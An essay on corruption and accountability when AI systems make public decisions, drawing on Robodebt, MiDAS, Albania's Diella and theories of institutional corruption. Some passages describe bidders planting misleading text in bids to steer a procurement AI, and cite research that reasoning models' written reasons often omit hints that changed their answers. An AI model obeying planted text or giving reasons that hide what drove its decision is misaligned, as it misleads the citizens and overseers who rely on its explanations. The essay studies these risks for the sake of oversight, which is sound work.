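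Ceva and Ferretti's definition of corruption is difficult to apply to an AI system. *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption* describes corruption as officeholders' interrelated action that contradicts the terms of their mandate. An AI system's output can contradict a mandate, but the system isn't an officeholder in their sense because it cannot owe its colleagues an explanation or demand one from them. The duty to explain has to fall on the people around it.

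In one of Ceva and Ferretti's examples, an officer who helps to allocate reconstruction money after a war writes a favourable assessment of a builder who has agreed to pass him part of the money. His colleagues know nothing of the deal and approve the assessment in good faith. They are not wilfully corrupt, but they can no longer do their duty of choosing the most efficient bidder. Ceva and Ferretti say the institution as a group can be called corrupt.

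If the officer is replaced by software that its builder has rigged, the colleagues are in the same position, but no corrupt officeholder put them there. On a strict reading of the theory, the institution has been deceived rather than corrupted. Ceva and Ferretti could still fault the colleagues if none of them could explain the score they had approved. That failure would exist even without the builder's interference, and it would also exist in an agency that relied on a system such as MiDAS without understanding its findings.

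Ceva and Ferretti's theory is useful for machine-run offices because it focuses on what the staff can justify. But critics say it underrates selfish motives and seems to make an official's colleagues the main victims of corruption. If software refuses a builder's sound plans, the builder has a stronger complaint than the clerk who can't explain the refusal. Ceva and Ferretti accept that officials must also answer to outside authorities and, in a democracy, to citizens, but they treat the duty to answer to colleagues as the distinctive one.

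### Is the word being stretched too far?

If a badly chosen score is corruption, then almost any defect in a government computer could be. MiDAS also misread scanned documents and used a faulty formula to spread people's income over time. Calling these errors corruption would not help anyone understand them, and the word would no longer distinguish a misread form from a stolen road budget. It could also lead investigators to look for bribes that nobody had paid and expose honest programmers to an accusation that implies dishonesty.

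The best reply is to keep the word "corruption" but restrict it to cases with a beneficiary. Corruption tends to last because the beneficiary wants it to. Errors from misread forms hurt people more or less at random, and nobody has a reason to defend them. But if an outsider has manipulated the system, its errors keep favouring him, and he will try to preserve them. Errors that keep harming the same people aren't enough to count as corruption, because software that handled hyphenated surnames badly would do that without anyone gaining.

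By this test, rewritten procurement code and lasting manipulation by outsiders are both corruption, whether or not the AI system seeks anything for itself. A bad score starts as a defect but can become corruption. For example, the manager of a permit office who earns a bonus for files closed might learn that the software is refusing sound plans. If he says nothing, he is using his office to protect his bonus, even though he hasn't touched the code.

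### Punishment, repair and redesign

One firm might win nine out of ten road contracts scored by a procurement system for several reasons. An official may have altered the code, the firm may have planted misleading text in its bids, the system may favor firms that have won before, or the firm may simply be the best. Investigators who see only the list of winners can't tell which reason applies. They need to know who, if anyone, changed the software, what the bidders submitted, and what the system was built to maximize.

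If an official altered the code, he should be punished, but somebody also has to repair the system and reopen the cases it decided. Dismissing an officer who takes bribes ends his bad decisions, whereas altered code will keep steering contracts to his friends after he has gone to prison. If the firm planted the text, the firm is to blame, and the office has to remove the text's influence and close the gap that let it in. Investigators should still check whether an insider sold the firm its knowledge of the system. If the score itself is at fault, the office has to redesign the system rather than restore an earlier version, which had the same fault. In that case, only people who knew about the harm or should have known should be punished.

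An office that treats the machine as the culprit may do none of this. The Lowy Institute reports a worry in the Western Balkans that AI ministers could become scapegoats, and quotes one observer's joke, "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." State witnesses have already told American lawyers challenging automated decisions that the computer was responsible. Rama took a better position, at least formally, in a speech to parliament published by the Albanian Government. He said the president's decree had made Diella part of his own responsibility as prime minister, which gives Albanians a person to question if a tender goes wrong.

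## Does an AI system in office reduce monopoly and discretion?

Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that a machine has no interests. Reformers have another argument for automation, which doesn't depend on whether a machine has interests. If a program applies one rule to every builder's plans, the clerk at the counter loses his discretion and has no decision to sell. But other people in the office may still have plenty of discretion, and the program may strengthen the office's monopoly.

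### The clerk with nothing to sell

Srivastava (2017), in *Tackling Corruption With Agents & ICT*, used Klitgaard's formula to compare how several countries register their residents. Kenyan officers had wide discretion to judge whether an applicant's documents were valid, and they could accept a senior official's signed statement instead. The American social security system accepted only documents on a fixed list, so its staff had little discretion, but a single agency handled every application and therefore had a monopoly. Srivastava noted that automating such a process first requires specifying its inputs and outputs exactly, and suggested that this precision may be the real reason automation seems to reduce corruption. If this is right, a strict paper checklist would achieve much of the same reduction.

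Officials at the Dutch student grants office once had wide discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that they gave a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. These officials took no bribes, but the same discretion would have let them sell a grant. A computer that receives only the application form can't base its decision on what an official happens to notice about a student.

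Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on similar agencies, which found that decisions complied with the law much better when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on the software too heavily. A partly automated office may therefore do worse than one that leaves the work to people.

Srivastava proposed a warning sign of corruption for both people and machines, which is that similar requests get different results or one takes much longer than the other. A clerk who delays the files of builders who don't pay bribes would show this sign. But a procurement program that gives ten extra points to any bid using one manufacturer's steel would not, even if the manufacturer had paid for the rule, because the program treats identical bids identically. Equal treatment is good evidence that nobody bargained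 over individual decisions, but it can't rule out a bargain with the person who wrote the rule.

### One decision-maker behind many counters

When our builder could go to an honest officer across town, he wouldn't pay the first officer more than 3,000, the cost of the delay. If the city gives both officers the same software and tells them to follow it, the second officer will give him the same answer as the first. He can still choose between two officers, but there is only one decision-maker, so a changed decision is again worth the full 10,000 to him.

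Many applicants never had a choice of officer, so automation does not change the agency's monopoly over them, but it does replace many separate judgements with one. Suppose a builder can apply to five offices, and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of sound plans. If the offices make their mistakes independently, all five will reject about 3 in 10,000 sound plans (0.2⁵ = 0.032 per cent). If all five use one model with the same error rate, a plan rejected by one office is rejected by all of them, so the figure rises to 2,000 in 10,000.

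In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that arbitrary decisions become wrong when they are repeated across a sector. In their view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people he turns away, because they can apply to firms with other quirks. If the whole sector uses one program with the same quirk, the same people lose most of their chances. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies were using the same screening product, HireVue. Creel and Hellman limit their argument to decisions without set criteria, as in most private hiring. A permit officer has to apply the council's standard, so even a single arbitrary refusal wrongs the builder.

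In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the idea that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out. They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. An applicant the first employer ranks second may well get the next job. The calculation for the five offices works only if each office accepts everyone above a fixed standard, so that more chances to pass mean more people pass.

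This objection is sound, and it separates two kinds of public decision. A road contract goes to one bidder whether or not towns share software, so sharing changes who wins but not how many bidders win. Permits and welfare benefits usually depend on a fixed standard, so an office can grant them to everyone who qualifies, and the arithmetic of the five offices applies to them.

Sharing one system across offices also makes it harder to shop for a mistaken approval, a benefit that critics of shared algorithms tend to neglect. Suppose each office wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe plans. A builder who takes an unsafe plan to five independent offices has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent chance of getting it approved by at least one. If all five offices use the same model, the chance stays at 20 per cent. A shared system therefore protects the public from dishonest applicants, though it also hurts honest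 ones who need a second opinion.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If five offices bought AI systems from five different suppliers, the systems' mistakes would still not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

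*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models answering 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 did worse than the best single model. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a few of the hardest required a document the models didn't have and one contained a mistake.

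*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. None of these studies measured decisions in a public office, but they give reason to doubt that a system from a second supplier would give a builder an independent judgement.

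Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect applicants. Each of 20 firms chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen its interviewees by lottery, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the harm, but it shows that 20 separate choices of model added little variety.

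### When a better algorithm makes worse decisions

Even an accurate shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own recruiters and that both firms would choose to use, but that gives them worse hires on average than their recruiters would have chosen.

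Suppose two towns each hire one engineer from the same three applicants, only one of whom is competent. Each town's own panel ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The software is better, ranking her first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 15 per cent. If both towns use it, the first hires the top name on the list and the second hires the next, so one of them hires her 65 + 20 = 85 per cent of the time.

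With separate panels, the first town hires her 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second town hires her 70 per cent of the time. In 60 per cent of these cases its panel ranked her first, and in 10 per cent it ranked her second, behind the person the first town has already hired. The chance that one of the towns hires her is therefore 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 per cent. Each town still has a better chance of hiring her if it uses the software, whatever the other town does, so both buy it, and together they become less likely to hire her than if both had kept their panels.

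The loss in this example is only three percentage points, and other work suggests that such losses are often modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that monoculture did not seem to threaten overall welfare gravely in that setting. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms were best at hiring strong applicants when they all used the latest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed their similarity. For a government, poorer average decisions are probably a weaker reason to avoid a shared system than the power it gives to anyone who can influence it.

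### The price of influence

Suppose a contractor wants favourable decisions in ten towns and approaches one official in each. If each approach carries an independent 5 per cent risk of exposure, he has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through all ten unnoticed. If the towns share one AI system and he can change it through a single insider at the same risk, his chance is 95 per cent.

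He may also pay less. Bribing ten officers, each with the threshold of 7,000 from our earlier example, would cost him at least 70,000. The insider is selling the decisions of ten towns and can demand far more than one officer could, but a bribe of 60,000 would still cost less than bribing the officers.

This comparison is weakest in assuming that the risk stays at 5 per cent. A government with one system to protect, rather than ten separate offices, can concentrate its auditors there. It would have to raise the chance of exposure from 5 to 40 per cent to make the single approach as dangerous as the ten. That may be possible if the program's owner records every change, but it would be much harder if the contractor can influence the system without changing its code.

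A single AI system makes it harder to obtain one favour through bribery, because a builder with unsafe plans can no longer try one officer after another until one agrees. The system ends this kind of bribery, but it is also a more valuable target for anyone who wants to influence many decisions at once.

Applicants can also try to raise their scores lawfully without improving what they offer. A shared algorithm may encourage this by giving them all the same target, though Hedden and Raghavan observe that when there are many algorithms, an applicant can pick one and tailor everything to it. They also note that bias may be easier to detect in a single algorithm, because investigators can trace every outcome to the same ranking.

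### How discretion moves upstream

Dutch officials gradually lost their discretion over student grants. In the mid-1960s computers stored students' details and printed the officers' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and the officer pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person considered an application only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves.

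Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a move from street-level bureaucracy, in which officials judge people they deal with directly, to screen-level and then system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the important staff are the designers, lawyers and managers who build and connect the software. They have to decide what a vague legal term means, which definition of income to use and which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new street-level bureaucrats because their choices settle what the law does in practice. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected.

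Unlike an official's decision on a single file, a designer's choice affects every file that meets the same condition. Suppose permit software gives each set of plans a risk score from 0 to 100 and refuses those above 70. If 500 of a year's 10,000 applications score between 65 and 70, an employee who lowers the limit to 65 refuses 500 more applications without reading any of them. The employee could also add a requirement that only one company's fire doors can meet. The company might pay a great deal for that change, and each builder who then bought its doors would be following the rules.

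In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, the management scholar Michael Santoro (2026) similarly argues that in recent systems discretion has moved into the choice of objectives, data, weights and performance measures, while human reviewers see only the final output. His main example is an invented city whose software gradually shifts investment towards its better-performing neighbourhoods, so he gives a reason for concern but not evidence of how often this happens. In a real case, Michigan's MiDAS, someone decided that a mismatch between records would count as fraud, and that decision did more harm than any single caseworker could have done.

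Moving discretion upstream also makes an office rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that replaced this procedure, the law fixed the fine whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which allow departures from a rule when it produces an unjust result. Such clauses are humane, but they again give officials a decision they can sell. Kenyan registration officers could accept signed statements for a similar purpose, which was part of what worried Srivastava. A government can limit the danger by keeping exceptions rare, but any official who can grant them has some discretion.

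### Language models bring judgement back

The older systems could apply only some kinds of law. Bovens and Zouridis explain that a program can easily apply a rule with an "if/then" structure, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast. A law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to program. People therefore still made many of the decisions that needed the most judgement.

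Language models weaken this barrier because they can work with open-ended text. Suppose a council forbids extensions that harm the character of a street. A conventional program can't apply that rule until someone turns it into measurements, but a language model can read the plans, the builder's letter and the neighbours' objections and produce a decision with reasons. Because nobody has specified what "character" means, the decision depends on the model's training and on how the council phrased its instructions. Some discretion has therefore moved from the designers back to the point of decision, where the model now exercises it.

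The choice of model can therefore affect the result. In the Colombian test, some models were right and others wrong on 67 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. Models can still share mistakes, since weaker models fail more often but tend to fail in the same direction. The best model answered about 90 per cent of these questions correctly. But when the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. They worked from memory, whereas an office could supply the relevant statutes. However, experts had agreed on the answers to these questions. Where the law leaves several outcomes open, there is even less reason to expect different models to choose the same one.

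The wording of an instruction can also affect decisions. "Refuse extensions that harm the street" and "approve extensions unless the harm is clear" may look like the same policy to a casual reader, but the second puts the burden of proof on the objectors. The employee who drafts the instruction may decide hundreds of doubtful cases by choosing one phrase. The builder's wording can matter too, because "a modest family extension" and a bare list of dimensions are different inputs to a model even if they describe the same building. Manrique and colleagues gave all their models identical instructions so that differences in wording wouldn't distort the comparison. They also turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. An office that leaves it on may give the same application two different results.

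This weakens Srivastava's warning sign. If a human clerk treats two similar builders differently, an auditor has reason to ask whether one of them paid. A language model may treat them differently even when nobody has interfered, and this ordinary variation can hide actual interference.

An AI system does make discretion easier for auditors to measure. Srivastava noted that an office often can't legally process the same request twice, and a human officer would remember the first attempt anyway. With a copy of the model, auditors can submit one application a hundred times in different words and measure how much the answer changes. If the refusal rate ranges from 5 to 40 per cent depending on the wording, the council knows that it has delegated a good deal of discretion, regardless of its rules.

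### When publishing the rules is enough

Defenders of automation can reply that discretion is easier to control when a system's designers hold it. Thousands of clerks decide cases in private and may never record their reasons, whereas a design team makes far fewer choices, which a government can publish. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to put their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens could check their own cases and challenge the designers' reading of the law.

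This reply is strong when the published rules fully determine the result and the office runs the version it published. A builder who is refused can then check the decision line by line, and a rival manufacturer can see that only one company's doors qualify. Someone must also have the power to correct the problems that publication reveals, as the court did with the Dutch travel expenses.

What people can do once they know the rule also matters. A builder who learns that plans need a second fire exit will add one, which is what the council wants. But people who learn the rules for detecting fraud can use them to avoid detection. Ukraine's State Audit Service developed 35 risk indicators to select public tenders for closer inspection. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the anti-corruption research centre U4, fraudulent bidders adapted as soon as they knew the indicators. Transparency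 International Ukraine responded with Dozorro, a machine-learning tool that its developer said would adjust as new tricks appeared. Dozorro is harder to evade because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of indicators, but this also leaves the public without a list to check.

Publication is least informative when the system is a language model. The council can publish its instruction about the character of the street and the model's name and version, but nobody can predict from these how the model will assess a particular extension. Builders and their critics would need to test the model themselves. If the supplier replaces it with a new version, the decisions may change even if the published instruction stays the same.

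## How can an AI system in office be held to account?

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who owes an explanation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, which can act on it. A permit office that publishes its system's decision rules online is transparent, but it is accountable only if some forum can also question it about a refusal and act on a bad answer.

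### Who is the actor?

If permit software refuses a builder's sound plans, the fault may lie with the programmers, the supplier, the official who wrote the instructions or the manager who bought the system. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, make the head answer for everyone below, hold any member responsible for what the organisation did, or judge each person by their own contribution. Judging individuals is the fairest basis for punishment, but the builder would have to find out who did what. The builder can claim compensation from the organisation without knowing that.

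AI makes the problem worse because suppliers often build systems from other firms' data and software. Lechterman (2021) points out in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that better records would solve part of this. In some systems, though, the chain is so long that nobody could separate the contributions even with complete records.

Lechterman also reports the view that software can be accountable, though not to blame, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But software is a poor fit for Bovens's definition of an actor, since it can't be under an obligation to anyone. Lechterman describes a more useful view, that a person can be accountable for harm done by a subordinate, a pet or a machine without being at fault. On this view, the agency that gave the software its authority should answer for the refusal, even if all its employees acted reasonably.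 A government can write this into law before it installs a system, which Albania did not clearly do for Diella.

It also matters whom the actor answers to. Lechterman cites the World Bank, which two scholars found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the council might receive monthly reports on a permit system's costs and processing times and withdraw the system if it missed its targets, while builders had nobody to ask about a refusal.

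### Does the explanation give the real reason?

A conventional program that applies fixed rules can accurately explain a refusal by listing the rules that led to it. A statistical model that combines hundreds of variables can't do this as easily. Researchers have developed tools that estimate how much each variable contributed to a score, or find the smallest change in an application that would have reversed the result. These tools help, but they don't check whether the data is correct. If a scanner misreads a builder's income, the tool will correctly report that low income led to the refusal, even though the refusal was wrong.

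Language models write fluent reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may have little to do with what produced the decisions. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

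Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result is a serious problem for an office that relies on written reasons. If a builder's letter mentions that the mayor supports his extension, a model could be swayed towards approval by that remark but cite only drainage and fire exits in its reasons. A forum reading those reasons would see no sign that the mayor's support had played a part.

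Human officials also give false reasons. An officer who approves a debtor's plans so that the debtor can repay him will cite drainage as his reason. But he usually knows his real reason, so investigators can look for the debt and cross-examine him. A model's written reasons may omit what influenced its decision without any attempt to deceive, and asking the model again may only produce another plausible explanation.

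### Who can question the system?

Bovens lists courts, auditors, elected politicians, professional bodies and interest groups among the possible forums. Each needs the standing to demand an answer, access to the evidence and enough skill to understand it. In the Michigan fraud cases, claimants had the standing to go to court, but many had never received proper notice of the accusation. Their lawyers had to fight for information about the MiDAS system that the defendants sometimes withheld as intellectual property. At some hearings the agency's staff couldn't produce evidence for the system's findings.

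People can have access to an AI system's code and still not understand it. Lechterman writes that when Reddit published the code of its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists couldn't agree on how to interpret it. For this reason, some scholars want to prohibit the use of models that nobody can interpret in high-stakes public decisions. That would make questioning much easier, but it would give up whatever accuracy the more complex models add.

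Many agencies rely instead on an employee who reviews the system's output. The reviewer is a kind of internal forum, with the power to reject a decision before it takes effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works by having 528 people choose job candidates with or without advice from simulated AI systems. When people had no advice, or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases.

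The participants had less at stake than an official does, and the experiment did not measure how often reviewers catch a plain factual error. But it shows why reviewing cases one by one may fail. The candidates were equally qualified, so each recommendation looked reasonable by itself, and the bias showed only in the overall pattern. A permit officer who sees ten refusals a day might find each one defensible and never notice that the software is favouring one firm.

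Santoro, who argued that discretion has moved upstream, calls reliance on such reviewers the "oversight fallacy". He proposes that governments set limits in advance, including automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range, and require suppliers to show that their systems respect these limits before winning a contract. Someone must still be willing to enforce the limits, but a forum can more easily judge whether an agency ignored a written limit than whether a reviewer was attentive enough.

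### When colleagues stop asking

Officials also question one another, and Ceva and Ferretti regard this as central to preventing corruption. Philosophers who build on their theory argue that automation, including automation meant to fight corruption, can weaken this practice. Officials can justify their decisions to colleagues only if they understand them. They are less able to do so when part of a decision comes from a model that is too complex to follow, that the supplier keeps secret, or that staff lack the training to understand.

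Officials may also stop trying to hold one another to account. An official can blame a software score for a decision, and a system that checks everyone for corruption may suggest that the government doesn't trust its staff. Suppose a clerk notices that one firm keeps winning road contracts. Without software, she might ask the colleague who assessed the bids. If one program scored the bids and another checks the scores for fraud, she may assume that somebody has already dealt with it. The software supplier's engineers then have more influence over the office's conduct than the clerk does, although they hold no office and her colleagues can't call them to account.

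The philosophers identify a danger but do not measure it, and in some offices officials question one another so little that not much would be lost. In a department where everyone takes bribes, an outside check may be the only one available. The philosophers would still accept software that flags possible problems for officials to investigate. They cite Ukraine's Dozorro as a better model than most, because government agencies and civil society groups helped design it.

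### What could a consequence be?

Bovens holds that an actor that faces no possible consequences is only providing information, rather than being held to account. These consequences need not be formal punishments. A forum may block or amend a decision, and an ombudsman who can't impose penalties may still secure redress. Actors also anticipate a forum's judgement and change their conduct beforehand. The expected penalty for bribery, pF (the chance of detection times the penalty), deters it in this way.

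Software has nothing to lose, so for the software itself the expected penalty, pF, is zero however likely detection is. Retraining can correct its future decisions, and withdrawal can end them. Like dismissing a corrupt officer, these measures stop the harm. But dismissal also makes the remaining officers more careful, whereas retraining or withdrawing one system will not make another system in the next town behave better.

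The threat of withdrawing an AI system can deter its supplier, who would lose a contract, and the agency using it, which would lose the money the system saves. But the threat works only if they believe it. A council that has dismissed its permit officers can't easily switch off the software that replaced them, and a supplier who knows this has less to fear from a bad audit.

Liability penalises an organisation that can weigh the penalty against the cost of preventing harm. Suppose a serious defect would cost builders 5 million, and a supplier can cut the chance of one from 10 to 2 per cent by spending 300,000 on tests. If the supplier must pay for all the harm, the tests reduce its expected liability by 0.08 × 5 million = 400,000, so it pays for them. If builders can prove their case only half the time, the reduction is 200,000 and the supplier skips the tests. If its contract caps liability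 at 1 million, the reduction is at most 80,000. Accountability for AI systems therefore depends heavily on details such as who keeps the records and the contract's terms on damages.

Liability is less effective against a public agency, because taxpayers pay the compensation. By then, the officials who chose the system may have moved to other jobs, perhaps after being promoted for the money it saved. To deter them, a government needs penalties that apply to individuals, even after they leave.

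### Is a machine easier to inspect than a clerk?

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human officials are also hard to hold to account, since a clerk forgets cases and may destroy notes. An office that uses software can record everything the software received and produced, keep a copy of the exact version, and run the case again. Lechterman describes thorough record-keeping as banal but often overlooked. He also mentions techniques for verifying that software matches its specification, which can give people more confidence in a system they can't fully explain.

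The repeated tests that measure a model's discretion also work when its explanations are unreliable. Suppose auditors suspect that a permit system favours one construction firm. They can resubmit a rival's refused plans many times under each firm's name, changing nothing else. If the approval rate rises from 10 per cent under the rival's name to 60 per cent under the other firm's, the name affects the decision, even if the model gives other reasons in writing.

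To make such tests possible, the office must keep the documents the system looked up as well as the application, and its contract must prevent the supplier from retiring the old version before auditors have finished with it. Auditors also have to guess correctly which bias to test for, since changing the firm's name will not reveal a preference for a certain brand of steel. If these conditions are met, a machine is probably easier to inspect than a clerk. But inspection only supplies evidence, and accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum to ask for that evidence, judge it and act on it.

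### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly accountability can fail even when the calculation is simple enough for anyone to check. The scheme raised debts against current and former welfare recipients. It used ordinary automation and "was not technically an AI system", according to a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023.

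Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked. The welfare department had for years compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers then examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure.

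If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the reported income evenly over a period, often the period of employment the employer had stated. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If her employer reported the A$13,000 as earned over the full year, the system would assign her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. She would then seem to have had undeclared income while unemployed, and the system could raise a debt for benefits she had been entitled to. The law required the department to use her actual income in each fortnight.

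The department's letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to push people online. Some recipients had to account for income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The rest could expect a debt based on averaging, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty.

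Bovens traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I made England's property holders give an account of what they owned. In modern usage, authorities answer to citizens instead. Under Robodebt, citizens again had to answer to the authorities, this time by explaining themselves against accusations the department had not checked.

Officials had good reason to know that the scheme was unlawful. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in early 2015 officials told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It also found that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office that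 coordinates government legal services all failed to hinder the scheme.

So the forums existed, but they did not work. The recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) suggest some of the reasons. The commission wanted officials to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also wanted the tribunal to publish its important first-instance welfare decisions, and the department to bring them to senior staff's attention. Without these steps, a tribunal can cancel one person's debt while the system keeps raising the same kind of debt against thousands of others.

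*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission before there was one, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero.

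Some consequences for individuals became possible only later. The commission put its referrals in a sealed chapter, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commissioner among the bodies that were to receive relevant parts of it. The commission also recommended changing the law so that the government could investigate and discipline former agency heads. An official who can avoid discipline by retiring faces a much smaller F.

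The commission's overview describes public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers in search of savings, but it describes no bribes. Whether their conduct counts as corruption depends on the definition, but it was a failure of accountability either way. Robodebt also shows that logs and replay may not be enough to ensure accountability. Anyone with a calculator could have reproduced its decisions, and lawyers had identified the flaw before the scheme began.

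### Which legal duties apply now?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Where it permits such decisions, it generally requires safeguards such as human intervention. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The regulation protects only individuals, so a construction company that was denied a contract can't use it.

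The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2027 to systems such as those that assess claims for public benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention building permits or public procurement, so some of the offices most exposed to bribery may not be subject to these duties even then.

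Australia's royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and rules open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider acting on these two. Such duties would give forums better evidence and clearer standing, but would not by themselves have stopped Robodebt, which already broke a law dating from 1991.

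## What is dependence corruption, and on whom do AI systems depend?

Klitgaard's formula helps explain why nobody stopped the public servants behind Robodebt, but not why they were so eager to please their ministers. Lawrence Lessig's theory of dependence corruption is about this pressure to please. He argues that an institution full of honest people can still go wrong if it comes to depend on someone whose wishes conflict with its purpose.

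### Lessig's definition of institutional corruption

In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), Lessig defined institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence", legal or even "currently ethical", that undermines an institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or making that purpose harder to achieve. Where trust matters to the purpose, the harm can include a loss of public trust or of the institution's trustworthiness. Lessig compared a corrupted institution to a compass that a nearby magnet pulls away from north, even though nothing inside the compass is broken.

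An influence is systemic if it is regular and predictable, and strategic if someone uses it to steer the institution away from its purpose. Laziness makes an office less effective but is not strategic, so it doesn't count as corruption. Money is the most common such influence, but Lessig thought ideology could corrupt a court without any payment.

The words "legal, or even currently ethical" exclude bribery and theft, which older theories already cover. "Currently" allows that people may change the rules once they recognise the problem. The definition also requires an effect, which people can judge only against a purpose, so an institution with no purpose can't be corrupt in this sense. The effect may be partial. A court swayed by ideology might decide most cases properly, because most raise no ideological question.

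Lessig meant his definition of corruption as an analytical tool, so calling an influence corrupting leaves open whether anyone should stop it. By his definition, the Washington Post "corrupted" Richard Nixon's presidency because its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, yet he considered this fully justified.

### Lesterland and the money election

Lessig's main example is the US Congress, which he explained in *Institutional Corruptions* (2013) through an imaginary country called Lesterland. It resembles the United States but holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05 per cent of the population, vote in the first. All adult citizens can vote in the second, but only candidates who did extremely well among the Lesters can run in it.

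The public still chooses the winner in Lesterland. But every serious candidate has strong reasons to please the Lesters, without being too obvious about it, and not to propose abolishing their election. Lessig argued that the United States has the same system, with campaign donors as the Lesters. In 2010, about 0.05 per cent of Americans gave the maximum amount to any congressional candidate. He thought the American version was worse, because Lesters come from every class and might try to act for the public, whereas donors tend to unite in a given election to win particular decisions.

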